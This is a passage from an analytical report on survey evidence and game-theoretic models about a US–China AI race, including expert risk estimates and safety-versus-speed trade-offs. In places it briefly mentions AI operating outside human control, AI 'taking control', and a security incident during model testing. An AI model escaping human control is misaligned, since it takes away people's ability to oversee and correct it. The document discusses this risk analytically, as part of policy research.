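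Competition ranks much higher among specialists in AI risk. In a study of 272 of them, described by MIT Sloan, "competitive dynamics" was one of the five leading risks, alongside dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons. The term can cover rivalry between companies as well as countries. The contrast with the 0.2% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is partly due to format, since the specialists rated risks from a list, while the researchers in that survey had to think of one themselves. Another reason is that people who study AI risk for a living have read a good deal about races.

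### The AI Risk Barometer

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security professionals a question closer to the race argument. It surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for its AI Risk Barometer. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and that nearly half of those had served in the Department of Defense. The institute recruited through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, sent 350 invitations and offered each person $150. The Future of Life Institute supported the project as a partner.

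Most respondents (85%) already worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, so the results are better read as the views of AI specialists within the American national security establishment. The institute calls the sample a cross-section of that establishment, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves warn that it probably has too many people who see AI as an important policy issue.

Asked to balance the speed of AI development against safety, respondents answered as follows.

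| Position | Share (%) | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2 | 2 |
| Lean toward speed | 27 | 30 |
| Balanced | 38 | 42 |
| Lean toward safety | 20 | 22 |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12 | 13 |

The two safety answers add up to 32% and the two speed answers to 29%, a difference of about three people. The report describes this as slightly skewed toward caution, but elsewhere it calls the respondents split, which is more accurate. Six times as many people strongly favoured safety as strongly favoured speed, which is a clearer difference. The question did not mention China.

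Another question came closer by asking how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent would accept less than 1%, and 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure, which leaves about 15% between 1% and 5%. The respondents work in the same field and mostly for the same government, yet the highest risks they would accept are more than twenty times the lowest.

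The institute compared these limits with each person's own estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than ten million people. According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions (61%), out of 111 respondents in total. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both, so they may have had a risk slightly below their limit in mind. The other 25 clearly put the risk above their limit.

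Even those 25 might not oppose racing, because if the strong race claim is right, an American slowdown would give up the benefits of leadership without removing the risk. The survey didn't measure how much of the danger respondents thought their own country could prevent.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only 26% put the chance of the ten-million-death catastrophe at 10% or more, and a majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%. Many must therefore have taken "outside human control" to mean something milder, such as a program exceeding its instructions or people gradually handing over decisions. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed a security incident that occurred while it was testing its models, so estimates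 might be higher now.

### China and arms control

Fifty-four percent of the security professionals expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Another 27% were uncertain, and most of the rest said it would depend on factors such as which country had the advantage. A forecast of escalation could lead someone to favor either a bigger US lead or talks between the two governments.

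Sixty-one percent of respondents said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% were opposed and 17% were uncertain. The question was about weapons, so the result doesn't show support for an agreement to slow AI development. Forty-four percent rated international coordination as effective against catastrophic risks, the lowest share for any approach listed, compared with at least 74% for testing and evaluating models. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least about one in six supported arms control agreements but didn't rate international coordination as effective.

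Respondents' written comments were also divided over whether to race or exercise restraint. Some stressed winning the competition, while others would move resources into arms control even if that meant giving up some capability. One suggested that the race might be decided by which country's models other governments and militaries come to rely on, rather than by who builds the most advanced one.

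When asked which kind of AI system to prioritise, only 10% of these professionals chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, as most people imagine AGI would be. Systems with just one of those features got 28% each, and those with neither got 22%. Most respondents would therefore prioritise something other than AGI, though they might still not want a rival to be the only one to have it.

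The Future of Life Institute's support could have influenced which questions the survey included and which results the report emphasised. It is less likely to explain the near tie between speed and safety, because a campaign for stricter limits would be unlikely to want that result. The survey also listed the answer options in the same order for everyone, which can favour those near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have been keener to sound responsible.

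### Experts and the public on the same questions

Experts and the public have answered some of the same survey questions, but none of these were about China. The table compares the answers, in per cent, of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed with those of the British public.

| View | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks | 87 | 57 |
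| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9 | 28 |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1 | 36 |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47 (universities), 43 (industry) | 37 |

Researchers are far more hopeful about AI than the public, although the two groups rank its harms in much the same order. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest, so nationality doesn't explain the differences between researchers and the public. On training data, researchers look stricter only because a quarter of the public said "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers, 49% of the public (37/75) wanted explicit permission, about the same as university researchers.

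A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found that the experts were more positive about AI than the public but that both groups wanted more regulation. In another survey they describe, by Bao and colleagues, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. People who see both have a reason to hurry and a reason to be careful, so asking them only about risks or only about benefits would miss part of their view.

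In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Americans put the US military among the groups they trusted most to develop AI, whereas AI researchers surveyed a year later had little trust in militaries. If that gap in trust persists, a race run by the Pentagon would appeal more to voters than to many of the researchers it would need to hire.

Other comparisons between the public and these experts are unsound. In September 2026, 64% of American adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, while 35% of researchers in AI Impacts' survey wanted slower progress. But the researchers answered three years earlier, came from many countries and were asked about a worldwide change of speed. A third of Americans told ABC News and the Washington Post that AI brings a high risk of human extinction, while most of the institute's security professionals put that risk below 1%. But the poll didn't define "high"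 numerically, and someone might well use that word for a 1% chance of everyone dying. The professionals' answers on speed and safety can't be compared with Gallup's 80% to 9% result either, because Gallup didn't offer the "balanced" option that the professionals chose most often.

### Who answers, and who signs

Most of the people invited to the researcher surveys never replied, and their opinions could change the results a good deal. If r is the share who replied, then

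true share = r × share among those who replied + (1 − r) × share among those who did not

Only 15% of those invited replied to the AI Impacts survey, and 35% of those who answered the question on pace wanted slower progress. If 45% of the people who never replied also wanted slower progress, the share among everyone invited would be about 44% (0.15 × 35 + 0.85 × 45), and slower progress would have been more popular than faster. Grace and colleagues found that most groups took part at similar rates, and they offered $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but seniority made little difference to how likely people thought extremely bad outcomes were. These checks are useful, but the opinions of those who did not reply remain unknown. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and analysed answers from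 a much smaller share of those they invited, so their results depend even more on who chose to reply.

Respondents' countries and employers matter too. Of the researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, a quarter (roughly 940) were in the United States and 8% (roughly 300) were in China. Those numbers would allow a rough comparison between the two countries, but the paper does not report one. The survey was in English, so it also missed Chinese researchers who publish only in Chinese. Interviews can help explain people's views, but they can't show how common those views are. For example, a professor interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls Chinese companies "very application oriented".

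About 77% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked in universities or research organisations. The companies that build the most advanced systems employ only a small part of the field, and their staff may see the race differently because they know more about their rivals or because their pay depends on the outcome. Respondents at companies were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks.

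In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote. It warned that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. The letter is good evidence that many insiders feel strongly enough to put their names to that view, but it doesn't show what share of them agree, because nobody counted the people who read it and decided not to sign. The signatories could be 5% of those eligible or 50%. Some who agreed may have stayed silent for fear of their employer, and others may have signed because their friends did.

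Company leaders' statements, including their recent calls to slow down, are even weaker evidence of what researchers think. Only a handful of people run these companies, and their public statements can affect investors, regulators and competitors. O'Donovan and colleagues, quoted in Tech Brew, complain that the wide range of views among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

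## Surveys in China and other countries

The race argument assumes that China would keep developing AI even if the United States slowed down. Surveys can show whether future engineers, future officials and ordinary citizens in China want to develop AI quickly, and whether they think of it as a contest with America at all, but few researchers have asked them. Surveys can't settle whether China would keep going, because its government doesn't need majority support to pursue AI.

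### Students at two elite universities

The most detailed answers come from students. Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2024 and reported the results in *Survey*, published for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. About half attended Tsinghua University and half Peking University, the country's two leading institutions. The researchers recruited on the "Treehole" forums, which only current students can use, and paid each participant a random sum of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. This method kept out bots and outsiders but reached only students who used the forums and chose to take part.

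Corvino and Li modelled their questions most directly on a 2023 survey of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The table compares the two surveys, in per cent.

| Question | Students: yes | Students: no | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35 | 43 | 51 for, 25 against |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 | 7 | – |
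| Worried about AI's effects on daily life | 31 | 49 | 72 worried little or not at all |
| The government should regulate AI | 85 | 6 | 70 for, 21 against |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26 | 61 | – |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 33 | 67 thought it at least moderately likely |

The body of the online report gives 85.3% for regulation and 60.7% for cooperation. The summary at the top gives 31% and 7%, apparently because it drops the digits before the decimal point.

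The students' optimism fits Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which lists China among the countries most hopeful about AI. But the students were not hostile to rules, and they were more worried than the Americans about daily life. The comparison is rough because it is between elite students and adults of all ages, surveyed a year apart.

More students opposed a pause than supported one. Corvino and Li did not ask them why. Fear of falling behind probably does not explain it, because the pause would have been worldwide. Some students may have objected that a pause would preserve the lead of American companies, which had the strongest models in the spring of 2024. Others may just have wanted the benefits of AI sooner. The American figure for support may also be a little high, because Rethink Priorities told its respondents about an open letter in which technology leaders called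 for a pause.

Rules were also far more popular than a pause in a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing. Corvino and Li report that 27% of its Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause in all research on large models. If each person could choose only one answer, a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%. But 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services.

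Chinese students ranked misaligned AI last among the most likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. Only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These answers are consistent, because someone can think extinction is among the worst things AI could cause and still think something else is more likely to cause it.

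To say that safe AI needs cooperation with the United States, students had to disagree with a statement that AI will be safe without it, so a habit of agreeing with every statement would have lowered the 61%. The same habit would have raised the 85% who agreed that the government should regulate AI. However, students who expect AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed with the statement about cooperation. The question also mentioned no drawback to cooperating, so it doesn't measure what students would give up for an agreement.

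### When respondents may be cautious

Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian state may give acceptable answers instead of honest ones. Their survey was anonymous, but students submitted WeChat IDs to get paid, and some might have worried about who else could see them. Corvino and Li identify the questions on regulation and cooperation as the two with political implications, and the majority agreed with the government on both.

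The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) describes another survey of Chinese opinion, in which respondents named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends. Yawei Liu of the Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, co-wrote the survey and said this answer "counters common sense in China". Liu and the other authors thought self-censorship had probably influenced some of their findings.

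If the official position is clear, caution pushes answers towards it, and it's possible to work out how much caution would overturn a result. Let t be the share who truly hold the official view, and c the share of everyone else who claim to hold it. Then

reported share = t + c × (1 − t)

which gives t = (reported share − c) / (1 − c).

Suppose one in five of the people who don't hold the official view pretend that they do. True support for regulation would then be 82% instead of the reported 85%, and the true share who think safe AI needs cooperation would be 51% instead of 61%. Support for regulation would fall to 50% only if 71% of the people who don't hold the official view were pretending, but for cooperation 21% would be enough. So fear alone is unlikely to explain the majority for regulation, but it could well explain the majority for cooperation.

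The same reasoning makes answers that go against the state more believable. China's leaders treat AI as critical to modernising the country, so the 35% support for a pause is probably, if anything, an underestimate. The students' top concern about AI was surveillance. The Chinese government uses facial recognition widely, so students seem unlikely to have invented that concern to please the authorities.

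For the extinction questions, the direction of the bias is less clear, because a cautious respondent today could find official support for either calm or concern. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering". But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has also released a safety framework which warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

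A list experiment would reduce the problem. Researchers give a random half of the sample several harmless statements and ask only *how many* each person agrees with. The other half gets the same list plus one sensitive statement. The difference between the two average counts estimates how many people agree with the sensitive statement, and usually nobody has to reveal their own view of it. The drawback is precision. If the counts had a standard deviation of 1, dividing 1,028 students into halves would give a margin of error of

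1.96 × √(1/514 + 1/514) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. With so small a sample, the method could test whether support for regulation was mostly pretence, but it would leave the question of cooperation open.

### The wider Chinese public and the United States

Two larger surveys cover China's rivalry with the United States, though neither is mainly about AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) surveyed 2,000 adults online for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), asking them to rate 17 threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Strategic competition with the United States ranked first, with an average of 3.60, and a technological blockade and decoupling against China ranked third, at 3.28. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields averaged 3.05, and uncontrolled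 general or superintelligent AI ranked thirteenth, at 2.86.

These respondents were therefore more worried about other countries cutting China off from technology than about AI escaping control. This is the closest Chinese counterpart to the American fear of falling behind, but people who fear a blockade may want secure supplies of chips without particularly wanting to beat anyone. Only 8% called technological competition the most important factor in relations with the United States, while 52% chose economic and trade interests.

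Seventy-nine percent believed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13% believed it wanted healthy competition. People in the first group may well see an American proposal to slow AI as another attempt to hold China back. The 79% figure also calls for caution, because it matches the official view and one of the centre's stated aims is to "explain and disseminate China's concepts and policy positions".

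The centre also ran a framing experiment in which some participants first read news about trade between the two countries. People who read nothing rated the United States 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 for those who read negative news, 48 for positive news and 50 for neutral news. The neutral text raised the rating slightly more than the positive one, so tone can't be the whole explanation. Among people who read nothing, 56% completely supported retaliating against American tariffs, compared with 49% of those who read positive news. If the four groups were equal in size, that gap is only just larger than chance would usually produce. News can apparently change how Chinese people feel about the United States, at least for a few minutes, but the experiment did not cover AI.

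People can be hostile to another country and still be interested in cooperating with it. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults by the Carter Center and Emory University, which ended on 1 January 2026. Seventy-three percent agreed that the United States was a threat to China's national security, and 68% saw common interests in technological innovation, so at least 41% (73 + 68 − 100) held both views. Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment likewise saw no clear conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. However, people who see common interests in innovation may not want common rules. The Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national ones.

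### Chinese experts in their own words

There is even less survey evidence on Chinese AI researchers. Corvino and Li mention one 2023 study by the Center for Long-Term AI, which surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields. Seventy-six percent thought that "strong AI", a term that covers both human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. People who expected it that late had little reason to race or to call for an emergency halt. Many of them may have changed their minds after seeing the AI of 2026.

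Most of what outsiders know about expert opinion in China comes from interviews and public statements. In June 2026 *WIRED* published an account of worried Chinese AI experts, based on interviews. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) summarises the warning that competition without cooperation carries cybersecurity risks that could be catastrophic for both countries. The remark that AI does not need "a Chernobyl moment" came from a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so it is not evidence of opinion in China. The interviews show that some experts are worried and why, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

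Xiao Qian, a Chinese expert who helped write the Tsinghua survey, calls the race framing "deeply misleading" in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay for the same centre. Xiao's objection is partly factual: supply chains, researchers and open-source software still cross borders, so one country's gain isn't simply the other's loss. Without asking either side to stop competing, the essay proposes small steps such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises on system failures and a way for the two governments to communicate after an AI incident. An official in Beijing could endorse all of these, so the essay is more useful as a guide to what China might discuss than as evidence of independent opinion.

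Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. Experts in both expressed concern about AGI, about AI escaping human control and about intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is evidence that some influential people in China take such risks seriously. But Wasil and Durgin were looking for statements on extreme risks, and experts who consider those risks unimportant seldom say so publicly, so the statements don't show how common these concerns are.

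*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three prominent scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, on the grounds that leading intellectuals help to shape Chinese policy. If so, these three scientists' views could influence China's decisions more than the average opinion of a thousand researchers.

### Who the rest of the world thinks is ahead

In Public First's June 2026 poll of 15 countries, respondents in 11 were more likely to name China than the United States as the leading AI power. Dahlkamp reports that the exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. Going by the list of countries in GZERO Media (2026), the 11 were Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore and South Africa. Public First did not poll in China.

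The Next Web describes a "clear majority" for China in all 11 countries, which is probably too strong. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share naming China in Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40%", which suggests it was below half. China more likely had the largest share there, with many people undecided. In Germany, only 23% named the United States, but the other 77% could have mostly chosen China or mostly had no answer.

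Japan, India and Vietnam all have territorial disputes with China, so people there may be reluctant to give it credit. This is a guess based on only three countries, and Indonesia, which was among the 11, also has a maritime dispute with China.

People who say which country leads in AI do not necessarily want a race. A German who thinks China is ahead might want Europe to build its own models, buy Chinese ones because they work, or regulate both. Respondents in the United States, Vietnam and India all put the United States ahead, but they differed on whether AI would benefit society. GZERO Media reports that Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about its effect on society, while Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

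Respondents also did not want to depend on whichever country was ahead in AI. They trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three quarters thought it was important to keep their data in their own country. Most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

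It's unclear whether people outside the US and China see AI development as a race. Asking who is ahead implies a contest, and people can choose an answer even if they had never thought of AI that way. Public First's respondents were more likely to rank AI development among their main concerns for the next five years than geopolitical rivalries. They often described AI "taking control", which could happen with or without a race.

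### Choosing a side, a set of rules or a pace

No survey appears to have asked people in other countries whether they want the United States or China to win. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) comes closest. It asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI. Respondents rated each separately, so they could trust all or none, and trusting a country to write good rules is different from wanting it to have the most powerful systems. Trust in the United States varied widely within countries. In Nigeria, 82% of young people trusted it, compared with 65% of older people. In Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties generally trusted the United States more than other people did, which suggests that some people were judging President Trump's government rather than America's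 record on AI.

The evidence on common rules is better. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in all five countries outside the contest (Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa) preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Across all seven countries, that preference was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace or in policing. But the proposals did not list the countries that would join, so a Brazilian could support international rules while imagining an agreement that China or the United States never signs.

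Researchers have asked Americans and small groups in China about a worldwide pause. Nobody seems to have asked Germans, Indians or Nigerians whether the United States and China should slow down, although an AI accident could harm them too and they have no say in either government.

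## How talk of a race could cause one

Chinese and American leaders may each decide how fast to develop AI partly by watching the other country. Each government could then race because it expects the other to, even if both would rather go slowly. People who argue that China would carry on whatever the United States did are assuming that China's plans are fixed.

AI development can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A government that builds AI to defend its networks can't easily prove that it will never use it to attack another country's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Each side has to guess how strong the other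 is and what it intends, and talk of a race can affect both guesses.

### Two countries and two choices

Suppose the United States and China each choose between caution and racing without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that country.

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is cautious** | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
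| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

Both countries do best if both are cautious. That is better even than winning alone, since a country that rushes may end up with an AI it can't control. The worst result for either is to be cautious while the other races. If p is the probability that China will be cautious, the United States can expect

caution: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Caution is the better choice when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. The same holds for China. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will stay.

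Race framing can lead American leaders to choose racing over caution by lowering p. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that China will be cautious. They expect 3.2 from caution and 2.8 from racing, so they hold back. After years of speeches about China's determination to win, they put the chance at 60%, although China has not changed. Racing is now slightly better (2.6 against 2.4), so they race. Once China sees this, it will race too, because racing gives it 2 instead of 0. American leaders can then cite China's behaviour as proof that they were right.

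The framing can also convince leaders that the winner will dominate the world for decades, in which case they might value a lone victory at 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any possible p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would race even if it were certain that the other would be cautious, and both would get 2 when they could have had 4.

A smaller exaggeration also does harm. If W is the prize for winning alone and is below 4, caution is better only when

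p > 2 / (6 − W)

At a prize of 3.5, each country needs to be more than 80% sure that the other will cooperate. Inspections and regular talks can restore trust, which is enough in a stag hunt. Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the countries would need to change the payoffs, such as through an agreement with penalties for breaking it.

Warnings about AI itself have the opposite effect. If both governments thought that mutual racing would probably end with AI out of control, they might value it at 0.5 instead of 2, and a 1/3 chance that the other would be cautious would be enough to justify caution. Katja Grace made a similar point in TIME in 2023, writing that in an AI race, unlike a classic arms race, the winner may be the AI rather than a country. She argued that whether rushing is worthwhile depends on such things as how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second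 means a small loss or a disaster.

### Talk, race and victory

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that race rhetoric, an actual race and its outcome each carry risks. The rhetoric is risky even before a race exists, because it may start one. A race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and makes conflict more likely. Even if the race itself does no harm, victory could leave too much power with too few people. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that a small group of American officials and developers could gain enough power to erode the democracy that racing was meant to protect.

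No single remedy would deal with all these risks. If politicians stopped saying "race", companies and governments already in a contest would still have reasons to hurry. Even perfect safety testing wouldn't stop the winner from abusing its position. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged real competition, noting that research groups were competing for a limited pool of talent and that China had announced ambitious goals. They looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

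Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, has since gone further. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he says that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case. It adds that many of the story's promoters benefit from it through investment or looser rules, and that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

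*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how talk of a race could cause one. AI companies use this talk to persuade officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders hear it too. If they accept that the country in second place faces permanent subjugation, they have reason either to catch up or to stop American development, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Either response would convince Americans that they had been right to worry. Several British experts share this concern, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, and think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can bring about the race it describes.

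### What a race does to safety

The two-country game assumes that racing is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models where the danger comes from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

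A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's skill, the leading team chooses

s = gap in skill / e

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than this, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%, and at an enmity of 0.2 or less the leader takes full precautions. Politicians who call a Chinese victory intolerable raise e, and those who say China is right behind shrink the gap that leaders think they have.

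More teams also mean more danger. Suppose skill varies evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is complete, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and four would choose 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

In the model, information about skill makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in this example can see each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals the gap in skill between them. That gap averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. Teams that know they are closely matched drop nearly all their precautions, and the extra care taken by teams with a large lead doesn't make up for it.

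These results depend on strong assumptions. The teams choose once, the first AI determines the whole outcome, and precautions always slow a team down. The teams can't sign agreements or inspect each other, and there is no regulator. They also know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Sharing safety research would help real developers who don't know this, so the model is not an argument against sharing it.

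Armstrong and colleagues' result on information seems to conflict with an argument by Sarah Kreps in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that competition is already making companies cut corners. Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start by mistake, whereas Armstrong and colleagues model accidents, so openness about capabilities could make war less likely and accidents more likely.

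### Older images of China

Leaders' trust in a rival may also depend on what they think its people are like. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race draws on much older fears of Asia. One is of a "clash of civilisations", in which the opposed values of the West and China make cooperation nearly impossible. For example, an American general said in 2023 that the United States had a moral compass because it was a "Judeo-Christian society", and that not everyone had one. Another is the "Yellow Peril", the fear that people from the East will invade or dominate the West. McInerney compares present coverage with the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s, when two laid-off car workers in Detroit killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American whom they blamed for the loss of jobs to Japan.

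If this imagery influences leaders, it would be especially damaging in the two-country game, because a government that thinks the Chinese are untrustworthy by nature will keep p low whatever China does or inspectors find. A government that distrusts China because of its past conduct can change its mind when the conduct changes.

McInerney followed American news coverage in 2022 and 2023 and analysed the language of selected articles and speeches. This can show that such imagery exists, but not how common it is or whether it makes readers more willing to race. Many worries about China don't depend on the imagery. McInerney accepts criticism of the Chinese government's authoritarianism and its violence against the Uyghurs, but objects to attributing them to culture instead of politics.

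### The case for taking the rivalry seriously

The two countries might compete just as hard if nobody called it a race. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) says officials are right to worry about military and economic advantage, because advanced AI will affect everything from weapons to medicine. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. If they are right, a low p is accurate, and the American government would be no safer if it avoided race language.

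Some supporters of racing say that a lead would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to spend more time on alignment. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, since doubling the gap between two teams improves safety as much as halving the enmity between them. But the leading team in the model always spends its whole lead on precautions, which a real government might not do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. They add that China might attack before the American lead became decisive, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. The lead may also not grow if China speeds up in response.

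Race language can also raise money for useful things. Werner, who opposes the framing, concedes that it is practically the only way to win support from both parties for spending on AI. Some of that money could protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, which a thief could copy and run. Werner considers protecting them the most important step for keeping the American lead. It also helps safety, because a thief wouldn't have to keep the developer's precautions.

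How far these arguments justify racing depends largely on the size of the prize. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, the first country to build AGI gains so much that each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. Mateusz breaks the usual case for racing into four claims:

- AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world;
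- it would be good for the United States to have that advantage;
- the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment;
- trying is its best option even if rivals respond.

People who argue for racing usually defend the last claim and take the others for granted. The third claim is especially doubtful. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. In the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade another nuclear power, because it could never be sure of destroying or stopping all of that power's weapons. Arbel and Tokson, in Lawfare, add that rivals quickly copy AI knowledge. The small gap between the best Chinese and American models, which Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also reports, is consistent with their point.

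These points suggest a prize closer to 3 than to 5. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, a small lead could become large before anyone had time to copy it, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this self-improvement may have begun. Leaders will act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a government could attack to prevent a decisive advantage that was never technically possible.

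### Whether the two countries want the same thing

A stronger objection to the race story is that China isn't trying to win the race Americans describe. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke accept that the countries are rivals in AI but argue that China is not racing to AGI. Kulacki agrees in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), as does *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). The table compares the two countries using the Wire China article, Kulacki's article, and Rendall and colleagues' paper.

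| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | "Global AI dominance" | AI as a means to long-term development |
| State project to build AGI | A congressional commission recommended one in 2024 | No public sign of one |
| Main government effort | Keeping American AI technology pre-eminent worldwide | Getting businesses to adopt AI |
| Companies | The leading ones pursue AGI | Some big ones pursue AGI, but many focus on products and robots |

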